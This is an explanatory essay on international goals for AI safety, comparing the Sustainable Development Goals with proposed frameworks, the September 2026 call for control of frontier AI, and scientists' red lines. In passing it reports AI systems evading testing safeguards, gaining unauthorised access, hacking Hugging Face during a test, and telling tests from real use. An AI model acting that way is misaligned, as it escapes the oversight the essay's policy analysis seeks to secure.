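# International Goals for AI Safety

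## What counts as an international goal for AI safety

An international goal for AI safety is an outcome that several states or institutions agree to pursue to reduce harm from artificial intelligence, whatever means each chooses. Examples include keeping advanced AI under human control, banning certain uses, testing models to common standards, and spreading the technology's benefits beyond the few countries that build it. Presidents and prime ministers, UN bodies, scientists and AI companies have all proposed such goals. Some proposals are a single sentence in a joint statement and others describe whole new organisations, so they are hard to compare without a common vocabulary.

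Most of these goals concern frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A general-purpose model can do many kinds of work, from drafting a letter to finding a flaw in software. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), from the World Internet Conference, a Beijing-based organisation with Chinese and foreign contributors, defines the term by capability because the frontier keeps moving. It sets no fixed threshold for a model's size or the computing power used to train it. This definition stays current as models improve, but it is awkward to write into law because a developer cannot easily tell in advance whether the law covers its next model.

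### The risks, and why they cross borders

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a scientific assessment guided by more than 100 experts, sorts the risks of general-purpose AI into three groups. Malicious use means using AI to do harm, for instance to run scams, break into computer networks or get help with a biological weapon. Malfunctions are unintended harms, ranging from invented facts and faulty code to loss of control, in which AI systems "operate outside of anyone's control, with no clear path to regaining control". Systemic risks come from the spread of AI through society, even when each system works as intended. For example, people may lose work or the habit of thinking for themselves.

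Loss of control is the most disputed of these. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* rests on evidence published before December 2025 and concludes that the systems of that time lacked the capabilities for it. By September 2026 leaders and ministers of 20 countries, with the president of the European Commission, were writing about AI systems that had got around testing safeguards and gained unauthorised access to real-world systems, in the statement that the President of the Republic of Finland published as *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026). A break-in falls short of loss of control as long as people can still shut the system down, but the earlier reassurance has dated. Much of the worry concerns what may come next. One prospect is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces more capable AI systems, with ever less human work. Another is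 superintelligence, AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. (Since September 2026 the US government has used "super intelligence" for AI in general, which is a different thing.)

*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) gives two reasons why AI safety needs international goals as well as national regulation. First, people can use AI products from other countries, and the effects of misuse and accidents also cross borders, so a country's own rules may fail to protect its residents. Second, AI brings large geopolitical advantages, so a government that fears falling behind has a motive to regulate too little. Norway is a small example of the first problem. *The European Systemic Risk Board (ESRB) warns against frontier AI models*, a notice from Norges Bank, the Norwegian central bank, about a warning from the EU's financial-stability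 watchdog, lists what Norwegian bodies published on the subject in spring 2026, including advice to the financial industry and a piece by the National Security Authority on Mythos, a model built by the American company Anthropic.

The benefits of safety work also cross borders. Safety research that anyone can read is close to a global public good, a benefit that nobody can withhold from any country and that one country can use without leaving less for others.

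### Principle, goal, target, rule, institution

Two examples help explain the vocabulary. The first is "fewer than 70 maternal deaths per 100,000 live births", which is target 3.1 of the Sustainable Development Goals, the UN's list of aims for 2030. The second is "AI must remain under human control", shortened from a line in the September 2026 call.

A principle is a value that guides many decisions, such as the equal worth of every life or the idea that AI should serve people. People never finish carrying out a principle, whereas a goal is a state of the world they could reach or keep, such as mothers surviving childbirth or humans staying in control of AI. A target is a goal with a quantity or threshold and a date. A rule sets out what a particular actor must or must not do. Examples include laws that require hospitals to report every maternal death or AI developers to keep a working shutdown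 procedure. A red line is a rule by which states agree to prohibit a use or behaviour of AI outright.

An institution is a body that carries out some of the work. Ho and colleagues distinguish the work from the bodies that might do it. They list eight functions, from safety research to monitoring compliance, and group them into four possible organisations, but add that the functions could be divided differently. States can therefore agree on a goal while disagreeing about whether it needs a new agency, an existing one or none.

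These steps run from the general to the specific, though not every goal has to go through all of them. A ban can go straight from goal to rule without a number in between. It is also easy to misjudge which step a sentence belongs to. "AI must remain under human control" is a goal because it names nobody who has to do anything, even though the "must" makes it sound like a rule.

Some writers use the term "meta-goal", which has no settled meaning. A workable definition is a high-level goal that more specific national goals, rules and programmes should jointly achieve. Human control can serve as one. One country might license large models, another might require outside tests, and a third might fund research on shutdown methods. Human control would then be the standard for judging whether these measures are together sufficient.

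### How the Sustainable Development Goals work

The UN General Assembly adopted the Sustainable Development Goals (SDGs) without a vote on 25 September 2015, in *Transforming our world* (2015), also known as the 2030 Agenda. It contains 17 goals, which are divided into 169 targets. Each target has indicators, the statistics used to measure progress. The United Nations' *SDG Indicators* counts 234 of them. The General Assembly adopted the first full set in July 2017, almost two years after the goals.

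For maternal deaths the chain runs from goal 3 (healthy lives for all) through target 3.1 to indicator 3.1.1, the maternal mortality ratio. WHO's *SDG indicator metadata* (2024) fixes what that ratio means. A maternal death is the death of a woman during pregnancy or within 42 days of its end, from a cause that the pregnancy or its management brought on or made worse. Accidents do not count. The World Health Organization (WHO) is the "custodian agency", responsible for global monitoring, and it works with four other UN-system bodies on the estimates. Since many countries fail to register all deaths, the statisticians do not simply count. They estimate the share of deaths among women aged 15 to 49 that have maternal causes, and apply that share to better-known totals:

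maternal mortality ratio = share of deaths with maternal causes × (all deaths of women aged 15–49 ÷ live births) × 100,000

They also correct for known gaps, for example by adding 10 per cent to maternal deaths from certain weaker sources to allow for deaths early in pregnancy. Each government sees the preliminary figures and can submit more data before publication. The estimates are published with a range of uncertainty. The estimate for 2020 was 223, with an 80 per cent chance that the true value lay between 202 and 255. New estimates appear every two to three years. The United Nations' *Good health and well-being* reports that the ratio fell from 328 in 2000 to 228 in 2015 and 197 in 2023.

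Governments also report on their own actions toward the goals through voluntary national reviews, which they present at a yearly UN forum. Thirty-six countries presented reviews in 2026, bringing the total since 2016 to 437, according to the United Nations' *UN forum concludes with renewed commitment to accelerate action*.

Target 3.1 is one of the better-made targets. Only about 30 per cent of the 169 include an explicit quantity, according to *Lessons from a Decade of Sustainable Development Goal Monitoring* (2026) by the IAEG-SDGs, the UN's expert group on the indicators. The group attributes much of this to the order of work. Statisticians sent the negotiators 29 technical notes, but diplomats settled the targets as a political package that nobody could reopen afterwards. The statisticians then had to find indicators for whatever the package contained. They now recommend that measurement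 experts take part from the start, advice that anyone drafting goals for AI could use. Whether the goals changed what governments do is a separate question. Of the 139 targets with trend data, 36 per cent are on track or making moderate progress, according to the United Nations' *SDGs Report Key Messages 2026* (2026).

### Turning human control into a target

To treat "AI must remain under human control" the same way, states would have to make the kinds of decisions behind indicator 3.1.1, and several of them are harder to make for AI.

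An international goal for AI safety needs to specify which systems it covers, because "AI" can mean anything from a spam filter to a model that can attack a company's network. One way to do this is to set a capability threshold, a measured level of AI ability at which agreed duties or limits begin to apply. States would have to choose the test and the score, and keep revising both as models improve. They would also have to decide whether to include models that a company uses internally and never releases, and whether to include military systems, which the World Internet Conference excluded from its study.

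"Control" needs a definition as precise as the 42-day line. Here, human control means people's ability to direct, monitor, correct and stop an AI system. A company may have some of these abilities without the others. For example, it might be able to stop a model that it cannot monitor. "Human" also needs defining, because a model that obeys a dictator in everything is under human control by this definition. Governments that endorse the sentence may mean control by the developer, by themselves or by the public, and they would have to specify which when setting a target.

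The indicator has to measure something that comes before a loss of control. Indicator 3.1.1 can count maternal deaths because there were about 260,000 in 2023, so a fall in the ratio is informative. A year without a loss of control might mean that the safeguards work, or only that no system was yet able to defeat them. The World Internet Conference tried an earlier measure for governments, using public information to score the readiness of 24 countries on 22 indicators. Fewer than 30 per cent had relatively stable arrangements for reporting incidents and near misses. This is useful to know, but it doesn't show whether the models in a country can be stopped.

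A closer measure would look at the models themselves. Suppose that outside evaluators run a drill on each one, in which staff must shut the model down and restore an earlier version within a set time. The indicator could then be:

control coverage = 100 × (models that passed a drill in the past 12 months ÷ all models above the capability threshold)

If developers declare 40 models and 34 pass, coverage is 85 per cent. If there are another ten models that they have not declared and nobody has tested, the true figure is 68 per cent. WHO has a similar problem with unregistered deaths, but it can correct for them using decades of surveys and censuses. Another problem has no counterpart in maternal health: the *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes models that increasingly distinguish tests from real use, so a model might pass the drill and behave differently outside it. *The 2026 Singapore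 Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) still lists loss-of-control risk assessment as a subject that needs research.

The last two parts of a goal are its level and its date, and the two examples differ on both. Target 3.1 allows some failure, since a ratio of 70 would still mean roughly 92,000 deaths a year at 2023 birth numbers, whereas the "must remain" wording on human control allows none. If a single loss of control could be catastrophic, 95 per cent coverage is hard to call a success, but requiring 100 per cent gives everyone a reason to define the threshold so that few models fall above it. People would have to keep control indefinitely, so the date can only be a deadline for proving that they have it. That deadline cannot be too far off. The *Preliminary Report* of the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, published in July 2026, warns that by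 the time evidence is clear it may be too late to act, so an indicator with a two-to-three-year cycle would be of little help.

An invented target that combines these elements might read, "By the end of 2028, and every year after that, all models above the agreed threshold, released or internal, will have passed a shutdown drill within the previous twelve months." People could check whether it was met. It covers only stopping, one of the four abilities in the definition, so other targets would have to cover directing, monitoring and correcting.

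### Declarations and binding agreements

Target 3.1 is precise but not legally binding, because the 2030 Agenda is a declaration, a political text that states endorse without legal obligation. Its wording is still strong, and in the United Nations (2015) text the heads of state "commit ourselves to working tirelessly" for its full implementation. A binding agreement is a treaty or convention that creates legal obligations for the states that ratify it, or formally accept it as law. Even a binding agreement can be so vague that no one could prove a breach.

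Declarations are easier to join, partly because a government can sign one without endorsing all of it. At the UN forum of July 2026, every member state voted for the final declaration, but several then asked to speak to clarify their positions or dissociate themselves from particular paragraphs, according to IISD's *Summary report, 7–15 July 2026* (2026).

### Six questions for any goal

Six questions show what a proposed goal would mean in practice. The table applies them to target 3.1, to the sentence about human control on its own, and to the invented drill target. Two definitions help with the fifth question. Verification means ways for one party to check that another is keeping an agreement. An AI safety institute is a state-backed technical body that tests advanced AI and studies its risks, whatever its current official name.

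| Question | Target 3.1 | "AI must remain under human control" | Invented drill target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whom does it bind? | All UN member states, politically; the ratio is global, so no country has a share of its own | Nobody by name | Developers of models above the threshold, through their home states |
| To what outcome? | Fewer maternal deaths | People keep control, in a sense left open | Staff can shut down and restore every such model |
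| By when? | 2030 | No date | End of 2028, then every year |
| How would anyone measure it? | Deaths per 100,000 live births, with a margin of error | No measure | Share of models that passed a drill |
| Who checks? | WHO and partner agencies, in consultation with governments | Nobody | Perhaps an AI safety institute from another state |
| What follows from failure? | No legal penalty | Nothing | Still to decide: publicity, a fine, or suspension of the model |

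States could answer all six questions about a goal and still have chosen a target that measures the wrong thing. They may also sometimes have to leave a cell empty to get a government to sign. A government that would never let foreign inspectors near its companies' models can still endorse the sentence in the middle column.

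## Goal frameworks modelled on the Sustainable Development Goals

A government that takes up goals for AI one at a time, starting with human control, can't easily tell whether it has left out something important. Several groups have therefore tried to write a complete set. The SDGs are an obvious model. *Deciding how to respond* (2025), a framework that helps policymakers judge AI systems by their effect on the SDGs, describes them as one of the few lists of goals widely accepted across borders.

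### A governance standard for transformative AI

The closest imitation of the Sustainable Development Goals is Gwyn Glasser's *Creating a Standard for TAI Governance* (2025). TAI stands for transformative AI, which usually means AI that would change society about as much as the industrial revolution did. Glasser thinks it could plausibly arrive this decade and that most or all governments are not on track to be ready. Experts have made many recommendations, from technical research to treaties, but have done little work on how to combine them, so each government has to sort through them alone. A shared standard would define readiness and give people a way to judge whether, for example, the EU's AI Act goes far enough.

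Glasser began with about 50 overviews of recommended measures, written by AI companies, governments, academics and civil society groups. After listing every measure they mention, Glasser merged or split the entries until all were at a similar level of detail. Glasser then grouped the measures by purpose in three rounds of sorting, and six experts on AI governance reviewed the result.

The sorting produced three high-level goals: develop the means to create safe transformative AI, ensure that the systems in use are safe, and make society resilient to the disruption they cause. Within these goals there are nine subgoals:

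1. Develop the technical means to create safe AI.
2. Establish best practices for creating safe AI.
3. Create "regulatory visibility", so that regulators can see what developers are doing.
4. Increase government control of AI.
5. Secure AI from bad actors.
6. Give frontier developers incentives to create safe AI.
7. Build society's resilience to disruption.
8. Build society's resilience to catastrophe.
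9. Take cross-cutting measures, which support several of the other subgoals at once.

This method identifies the measures experts recommend but doesn't assess the evidence for each one. Overviews tend to draw on one another, so a measure that appears in many may have only a few independent supporters. Six reviewers are enough to improve the categories but too few to establish the "substantial expert alignment" that Glasser sees behind the standard. Diplomats negotiated every one of the SDGs, but no government has negotiated any part of this standard.

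Some of the nine are also not quite goals. "Increase government control" and "give developers incentives" are closer to means, and a state could object to either and still want safe AI as much as other states do. The ninth is a catch-all category.

Arrows in Glasser's diagram mark dependencies, where success in one part has significant implications for another. One dependency runs from subgoal 1 to subgoal 2, because developers can't adopt a safety practice until someone has worked out how to do it. For example, if researchers can make tests for dangerous capabilities reliable, running them before release can become standard practice. Regulators can then ask for the results, which serves subgoal 3, and governments can reward developers who do well, which serves subgoal 6. If the tests are unreliable, regulators receive reassuring results and developers are rewarded even though nobody knows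 what the model can do.

What a government should do in the second case is less clear. It could delay releases, pay for more research, or put its effort into resilience, which depends less on tests. Glasser asks in the introduction how success or failure in evaluating models should determine later steps, but the standard does not yet include an answer. The next steps Glasser proposes include a fuller map of dependencies, a check for missing measures, and trial assessments of existing laws.

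### Would states do these things anyway?

A commenter who liked the proposal pointed out that most of its items are things countries should do out of self-interest, without much need for cooperation, and thought this made the standard a little unlike the SDGs. The commenter also suggested adding principles for international regulation that countries could accept even while their rhetoric stays competitive.

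Glasser answered that principles like those in the United Nations' *Governing AI for Humanity* were out of scope for now. (The first is that AI should be governed inclusively and for the benefit of all.) But Glasser gave three ways the standard could still support cooperation. An international body could use it as a strategy and set minimum objectives under each goal for countries to reach by a given time. Without such a body, states that endorsed the standard would share a language and more objectives. Even if only one country or city endorsed it, that government would find international cooperation among the options for stopping bad actors, because other people's AI affects its own security.

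A list of mostly domestic goals can still be an international one. Most of the SDGs also describe things that countries want for their own sake, such as fewer deaths in childbirth. Cooperation is mainly the subject of Goal 17, whose targets concern trade, aid, finance and technology transfer. *Deciding how to respond* leaves Goal 17 out of its framework for this reason.

However, the objection is stronger for AI than for maternal health, because a country can reduce its own maternal mortality alone, but its national rules can't keep out the risks of foreign AI. A set of goals for AI therefore needs an equivalent of Goal 17 much more than the SDGs need Goal 17 itself, and Glasser's set doesn't include one.

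The three replies don't fill this gap. The first depends on a body whose objectives the leading AI states would accept, but there is no explanation of why they would. The second is more convincing, since shared terms take little effort to adopt and would help regulators share information. But two states can share a subgoal and still work against each other. If the United States and China both adopted "increase government control of AI" and "secure AI from bad actors", each might regard the other as the bad actor, tighten control over its own companies and restrict its exports. Both would be making progress by the standard while the race between them continued.

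The third reply comes close to supporting the objection, because if other people's AI affects a country's security, cooperation deserves its own subgoal. That subgoal would have to cover more than bad actors, since a well-meaning foreign company can also lose control of a model. Glasser shows that an international body or a group of states could use the standard, but the objection stands because the standard leaves out most of what states can only achieve together. A tenth subgoal might fix this, for example that no state should gain an advantage by skipping safety measures that others keep. States would then need a way to find out who was skipping them.

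### Starting from what states cannot do alone

In 2023, Ho and ten co-authors, a group that included people at Google DeepMind and OpenAI, started instead from where national action falls short. They listed eight functions that might need to be performed internationally, then judged which of these would serve each of four objectives.

| Function | Spread beneficial technology | Harmonise regulation | Ensure safe development and use | Manage geopolitical risk | Existing efforts in 2023 | Possible institution |
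|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conduct or support safety research | No | No | Maybe | No | None listed | AI Safety Project |
| Build consensus on opportunities and risks | Yes | No | Yes | No | OECD, Global Partnership on AI, G7, International Telecommunication Union | Commission on Frontier AI |
| Develop frontier AI | Maybe | No | Maybe | Maybe | None listed | Frontier AI Collaborative |
| Distribute AI and enable access | Yes | No | Maybe | Maybe | None listed | Frontier AI Collaborative |
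| Set safety norms and standards | No | Yes | Yes | No | The standards bodies ISO and IEC | Advanced AI Governance Organization |
| Support implementation of standards | No | Yes | Yes | No | None listed | Advanced AI Governance Organization |
| Monitor compliance | No | No | Maybe | Yes | None listed | Advanced AI Governance Organization |
| Control inputs such as chips, models and data | No | No | Maybe | Yes | Export controls on semiconductors | Advanced AI Governance Organization |

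Glasser's list lacks the fourth objective, managing geopolitical risk, which deals with the pressure on competing states to regulate too little. Only monitoring compliance and controlling inputs get a clear "yes" for this objective. In 2023 nobody was monitoring compliance internationally, and the only controls on inputs were American, Japanese and Dutch rules against selling certain chips and chipmaking equipment to China. Because some states imposed these rules against another, they were far from a shared goal.

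Parts of the table are now out of date. For instance, the UN's scientific panel on AI has since taken up some of the consensus-building. The table's main limitation as a set of goals is that its functions describe work rather than results, and an institution can do its work without achieving anything. Inspectors could, for example, visit every developer on schedule while the models became steadily more dangerous.

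### Two frameworks from the World Internet Conference

The longest list of this kind is in the World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025). The organisation published a second report, on frontier AI, in November 2026. Zeng Yi of the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge led both projects, and the writing groups came from institutions in Beijing. The contributors include Chinese companies such as Alibaba Cloud and Lenovo, Chinese state bodies, and foreign academics such as Wendy Hall of the University of Southampton. The British Standards Institution and the safety organisation SaferAI joined for the second report. Neither report's contributors include an American developer of frontier models. Being listed as a contributor does not imply endorsement, since the World Internet Conference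 notes in the 2026 report that it does not represent the position of any individual, institution or country.

The 2025 framework takes positions on some disputed questions. It proposes a system centred on the UN, criticises export controls and "technological blockades", and uses the phrase "community with a shared future for humankind", a stock phrase of Chinese foreign policy. Its four headings are safety, the inclusion of all countries, the division of responsibilities, and lasting cooperation through the UN. An appendix turns these into 25 mechanisms, each with the problem it addresses, the expected outcome and a precedent from another field. One is an emergency protocol that would let several countries quickly suspend risky experiments, halt a model's deployment or freeze financial flows. Its precedent is the emergency committee that the WHO convenes during disease outbreaks.

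Ten of the mechanisms fall under safety and nine under inclusion. The World Internet Conference supports the emphasis on inclusion by noting that 118 of the UN's 193 member states had taken part in none of seven major AI governance initiatives. A set of goals for everyone would have to win the support of these countries.

By 2026 the same group had turned to a more modest project, a shared vocabulary for risk with five categories: misuse and crime, the integrity of information, failures in critical systems, slow changes to society and thinking, and catastrophic or existential risks. Existing schemes classify the same events differently. Before Ireland's 2025 presidential election, for example, a fake video showed a candidate withdrawing. The new vocabulary would class this mainly under information integrity, while the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which has three categories, would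 count it as malicious use. Two regulators using different schemes would therefore get different totals for the same year. A shared vocabulary would help with that, but agreeing on one would not commit governments to reducing the risks.

The 2026 report also proposes five areas of cooperation: evaluating models, verifying safety commitments, handling incidents, governing AI agents and open models, and building the capacity of countries with fewer resources. An AI agent is a system that plans and carries out tasks with little human help. An open model is one whose parameters anyone can download.

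### The six questions

The table puts the six questions from the previous section to each set.

| Question | Governance standard (2025) | Functions table (2023) | Global framework (2025) | Risk vocabulary and cooperation plan (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whom does it bind? | Nobody; any government could adopt it | Nobody | Nobody yet; later conventions could bind states | Nobody; it suggests tasks for governments, companies and others |
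| To what outcome? | Readiness for transformative AI | Four broad objectives | An expected outcome for each of 25 mechanisms | Evidence, commitments and incident reports that others can check and use |
| By when? | No date | No date | No date | No date |
| How would anyone measure it? | By assessing laws against the nine subgoals; no scoring method yet | No measure | Regular assessments of each country; no indicators yet | 22 indicators of national readiness |
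| Who checks? | Nobody named | Perhaps the Advanced AI Governance Organization | A UN platform with some power of oversight | The writing group, from public information |
| What follows from failure? | Nothing | Left open | Damage to a country's reputation | Nothing |

None of the four sets of goals has a date, so none contains a target. The 2026 readiness assessment is closest in structure to the SDGs, because the World Internet Conference breaks its 22 indicators into 130 smaller ones that people can look up. These include whether a country has a national AI strategy or an official channel for reporting incidents, and whether a regulator has ever suspended or restricted a system. They mostly cover governance arrangements rather than how safe the models are.

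### What a list leaves undecided

The standard has arrows and the 2025 framework calls safety the foremost objective, but neither sets out what a government should do first when it can't do everything. The 2026 report gives the most guidance on this, sorting situations by urgency and potential consequences. Urgency depends on the harm already occurring, how fast it spreads and how much time remains to intervene. Consequences depend on how far the harm could reach, how long it would last and whether anyone could undo it.

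| | Limited, easily corrected consequences | Widespread or irreversible consequences |
|---|---|---|
| More urgent | Respond quickly and contain the harm | Test before deployment and keep the means to intervene |
| Less urgent | Manage routinely and review from time to time | Monitor over the long term and adjust early |

This is a sensible guide to the kind of response each situation needs. It does not rank the situations, though its writers say that limited resources force trade-offs. Suppose an AI safety institute has ten evaluators, fraud with cloned voices is spreading, and a company wants to release a model that might help someone make a biological weapon. Both cases are in the top row, and the institute still has to decide how many evaluators to put on each. The NYU Center on International Cooperation's *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance 2026* (2026) proposes an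 explicitly sequenced roadmap for the UN's yearly talks on AI. A sequence would help with deciding what to do first, but the institute has to divide its staff between two things it must do at once.

Goals can also conflict. The 2025 framework calls for computing power, algorithms and data to flow to countries that are behind, but also for international rules on computing power, data and open-source algorithms to keep dangerous uses from spreading. It addresses this conflict mainly by calling for "controlled" technology transfer, which leaves open who controls it and which models are too dangerous to share. Ho and colleagues raised the same difficulty in 2023, warning that the dual-use nature of general-purpose AI might keep their proposed Frontier AI Collaborative from distributing beneficial systems widely.

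Glasser's subgoals have a smaller version of this problem. A regulator that demands copies of advanced models for testing gains visibility, but each extra copy is another that could be stolen. The SDGs have such conflicts too. *Deciding how to respond* cites a 2020 study which found that AI could help achieve 134 of the 169 targets and hinder 59. These add up to 193, so AI could both help and hinder at least 24 of the targets.

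Third, most of these lists do not say who should do what. The 2026 report offers a good general rule, that responsibility should follow actual control over models and their uses, access to information and the ability to respond. The rule works well when one company builds and runs a system, but it is harder to apply when a company in one country publishes an open model, a programmer in a second country removes its safeguards, and a criminal uses the altered version to attack a hospital in a third. The company no longer controls the model, the programmer may be anonymous, and the government of the hospital's country has the strongest reason to act but no authority over either of them.

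For such cases the World Internet Conference recommends releasing open models in phases, recording how others use and redistribute them, and exploring ways to trace responsibility across borders. It does not say which of the three governments should open the investigation, or whether the other two would have to help. Fewer than 30 per cent of the 24 countries in its assessment had relatively stable arrangements for recognising each other's certificates, settling disputes and enforcing rules across borders.

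## Keeping advanced AI under human control

Human control probably has wider verbal support than any other goal for AI. In November 2023, at a summit at Bletchley Park in England, 28 governments, including the United States and China, and the European Union signed a statement that listed "unintended issues of control" among AI's substantial risks, Computer Weekly reported. In September 2026 a group of leaders asked companies and states to act on that risk, but neither the United States nor China joined them.

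### The September 2026 call

Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, and Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, launched *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* on 21 September 2026, as leaders gathered for the UN General Assembly. Støre had explained the motive a few days earlier in Digi.no's *KI-advarsler har fått Støre til å ringe utlandet* (2026), saying that the authorities would have stepped in if the heads of three arms companies had said they were losing control of what they made.

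The short text gives two reasons for acting now: the recent break-ins by AI systems, and warnings from leading scientists and executives that AI development could outpace people's ability to manage the risks. Its central sentence is "AI must remain under human direction, oversight and control." The signatories add that AI's development and use must follow international law, and that stronger oversight should not widen the gap between countries in access to AI's benefits.

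The leaders ask companies for transparent safety protocols, with mandatory testing before deployment and independent evaluation by qualified people who have enough access to judge the risks. The request is addressed to companies, although only a government can make testing mandatory. An AFP report in The Jakarta Post, *Leaders push for global AI safeguards as UN week opens* (2026), described the leaders as urging "binding safety measures", but signing the text did not commit anyone to pass a law.

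Governments and regional organisations should coordinate common standards, share reports of serious incidents, and make sure countries in every region have access to scientific expertise and trusted evaluation. UN member states should build on existing mechanisms and "explore creating" an international institution that would set standards, enable verification and convene states when AI systems cross capability thresholds. When a threshold was crossed, the institution could only call a meeting, and the states attending would decide whether to act. The signatories leave open who would set the thresholds and who would report that a model had crossed one. If the model was unreleased, its developer would probably have to report it.

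The official list of signatories that the President of the Republic of Finland published on 21 September 2026 has 22 names, representing 20 countries and the European Commission, because Finland's president and prime minister both signed. Other counts differ, partly because the statement stayed open for endorsement. Stanciuc, in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (2026), counted 21 countries and the Commission on 22 September. Perspektif's *26 Ülkeden Yapay Zekâ İçin Küresel Denetim Çağrısı* (2026) reported 26 countries on 25 September, and Teraz.sk's *Nórsko žiada EÚ, aby sa sústredila na konkrétne výsledky v oblasti AI* (2026) reported about 30 on 2 November.

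The first signatories included Germany, Canada, Australia, Singapore, Kenya and South Africa. The United States, China, the United Kingdom, France, Japan and India had not signed by 22 September, according to Stanciuc. All six had signed the earlier Bletchley Declaration. Although Britain had not signed the new text, its prime minister, Andy Burnham, said the same week that he wanted to broker a global AI agreement during the country's coming G20 presidency.

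Some Norwegian academics criticized the appeal. Morten Goodwin, a professor of AI at the University of Agder, pointed out that Støre's signature does not determine what an American company develops, as Eriksen reported in *Hard kritikk mot Støres KI-opprop* (2026). Malcolm Langford, a law professor at the University of Oslo, called the text a promise to make rules, with no treaty, obligation or penalty behind it. Goodwin acknowledged that such appeals might do some good in the long run. Støre accepts that international control can't succeed without the United States and China.

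Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, a campaigning think tank, welcomed the leaders' calls but wanted practical measures. In his *Statement* (2026), he proposed measures including licences that require companies to guarantee their systems will be controllable, both before development and before release, criminal liability for executives, and a halt to the most dangerous capabilities, particularly recursive self-improvement. Requiring a licence before development would fill a gap in the September text, because testing can itself be dangerous. That summer, AI agents hacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, during a test that OpenAI was running.

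### What Chinese and Western scientists agreed

A group of scientists had already worked out a much more detailed programme. The International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) bring together senior researchers from China and the West. Participants include Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Andrew Yao, who have all won the Turing Award, computing's highest prize, and Ya-Qin Zhang, a former president of the Chinese technology company Baidu. They first met in England in 2023. Gardels, in *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*, compares the meetings to the Pugwash conferences, at which scientists from both sides of the Cold War discussed how to limit nuclear weapons. (Gardels co-founded the institute that hosted the third meeting, so this is a friendly comparison.)

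In Beijing in 2024, the participants drew up a list of red lines. According to Gardels's summary, these would prohibit developing AI systems that can autonomously replicate or improve themselves, seek power or deceive their creators, or that enable people to build weapons of mass destruction or conduct cyberattacks.

IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, issued in Venice in September 2024, proposes how states could enforce red lines for AI. Developers would register their models with a national authority and test them against "early-warning thresholds", levels of ability that suggest a model may be close to crossing a red line. Limited testing would be enough for models below the thresholds, but for those above them the developer would have to submit a safety case, a quantitative analysis that would convince the scientific community that the design is safe. Outside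 auditors would check the developer's claims with access to its staff, systems and records, and a state could require independent experts to approve the safety case before any further training or deployment. Monitoring would continue after release, with automatic checks that shut the model down if someone ran it in conditions the safety case did not cover.

An international body would bring the national authorities together and ensure that every state adopted a minimum set of measures, including model registration and tripwires, which are warning signs agreed in advance that trigger a response. Later it could help enforce the rules, for example by making market access depend on compliance. In the longer term, the scientists wanted an international regime to prevent the development of models that could cause a global catastrophe.

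They also proposed funds for independent research on safety and verification. In the version that Gardels printed, the funds would grow to a third of spending on AI research and development. The IDAIS (2024) version has "a significant fraction" instead of a third.

The safety case is the most demanding part of the Venice plan. The same statement concedes that "we have not yet developed the necessary science to control" such advanced systems, and that testing gives only a coarse understanding of a model. On a strict reading, a state that required a convincing safety case would have to block every model above the thresholds until that science existed. A looser reading would let developers submit the best argument available, but some of those arguments would be weak.

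In Shanghai in July 2025, the group devoted its entire statement to human control of AI. It asked for safety assurances from frontier developers, red lines that states could verify, and investment in methods for building AI that is safe by design.

The scientists spoke for themselves and could not commit their governments. Still, the three statements show that experts on both sides of the main political divide can agree on fairly precise descriptions of the problem, so the leaders' text can't be vague simply because there was nothing more precise to sign.

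### Four meanings of control

The leaders' sentence uses the terms "direction, oversight and control" without defining them. When people talk about "control" of AI, they usually mean one of four things.

One form of human control is approval, where the system proposes an action and a person must agree before it happens. Most people would want an AI to handle a large bank transfer this way. Approval works badly when there are many actions. If an AI agent takes 3,000 steps in a day and someone spends 20 seconds on each, checking them takes nearly 17 hours. In practice, the person would approve most of them without properly checking.

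Stopping takes less of people's time, because the system acts by itself unless someone switches it off. But a switch is useful only if people notice the problem before the harm is done and can switch off every copy of the system. The automatic shutdown in the Venice plan is a borderline case, because software stops the system and people only decide beforehand when it should do so.

Developers should understand a system well enough to predict roughly what it will do in a new situation, and to correct its behaviour when it turns out wrong. A company with only an off switch could stop a failure but wouldn't know how to prevent the next one.

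The fourth meaning of control is political, where elected institutions decide what the system may do and for whom. A parliament could have this kind of control without understanding the technology in detail, as parliaments do with nuclear power, but it would need reliable information from people who understand it.

In the Finnish press release for the call, *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), Stubb wants people to be in the driver's seat, and Støre wants the most advanced models to develop at a pace that lets people keep control. A driver steers, brakes and understands the car, so Stubb's image covers the first three meanings fairly well, but it doesn't address who should have control.

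### Three hard cases

A chatbot that drafts letters can satisfy all four meanings at once, so the differences between them are easy to miss. The differences appear in cases like the three below.

| Meaning of control | AI that runs research | Missile defence too fast for approval | Obedient model with one master |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person approves each act | Only at a few checkpoints | No | Yes |
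| People can stop the system | Yes, if they notice a problem | Yes, but rarely in time | Yes, if the master wants to |
| Developers can predict and correct it | Doubtful | As far as tests resemble battle | Yes |
| Elected institutions decide how it is used | Only if they know about it | Yes, in advance | No |

Suppose a company lets a model plan and run the experiments for developing its successor, while two researchers read a summary each morning. The researchers can stop the work at any time, but they may never see a reason to, since the likely harm is a hidden flaw in the next model. With each round, they also know less about how the newest model came to behave as it does. Requiring their approval is still feasible at a few points, such as the start of a large training run, but they would be relying on the model's own account of what it was about to do.

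The September call is of little help here because its signatories asked for testing before deployment, and a company might reasonably claim that it has not deployed a model it uses only in its own laboratory. The Venice plan covers this situation better, since experts could have to approve a safety case before further training. The Beijing red line against systems that improve themselves "autonomously" may also apply, depending on whether the work still counts as autonomous when two people read a daily summary.

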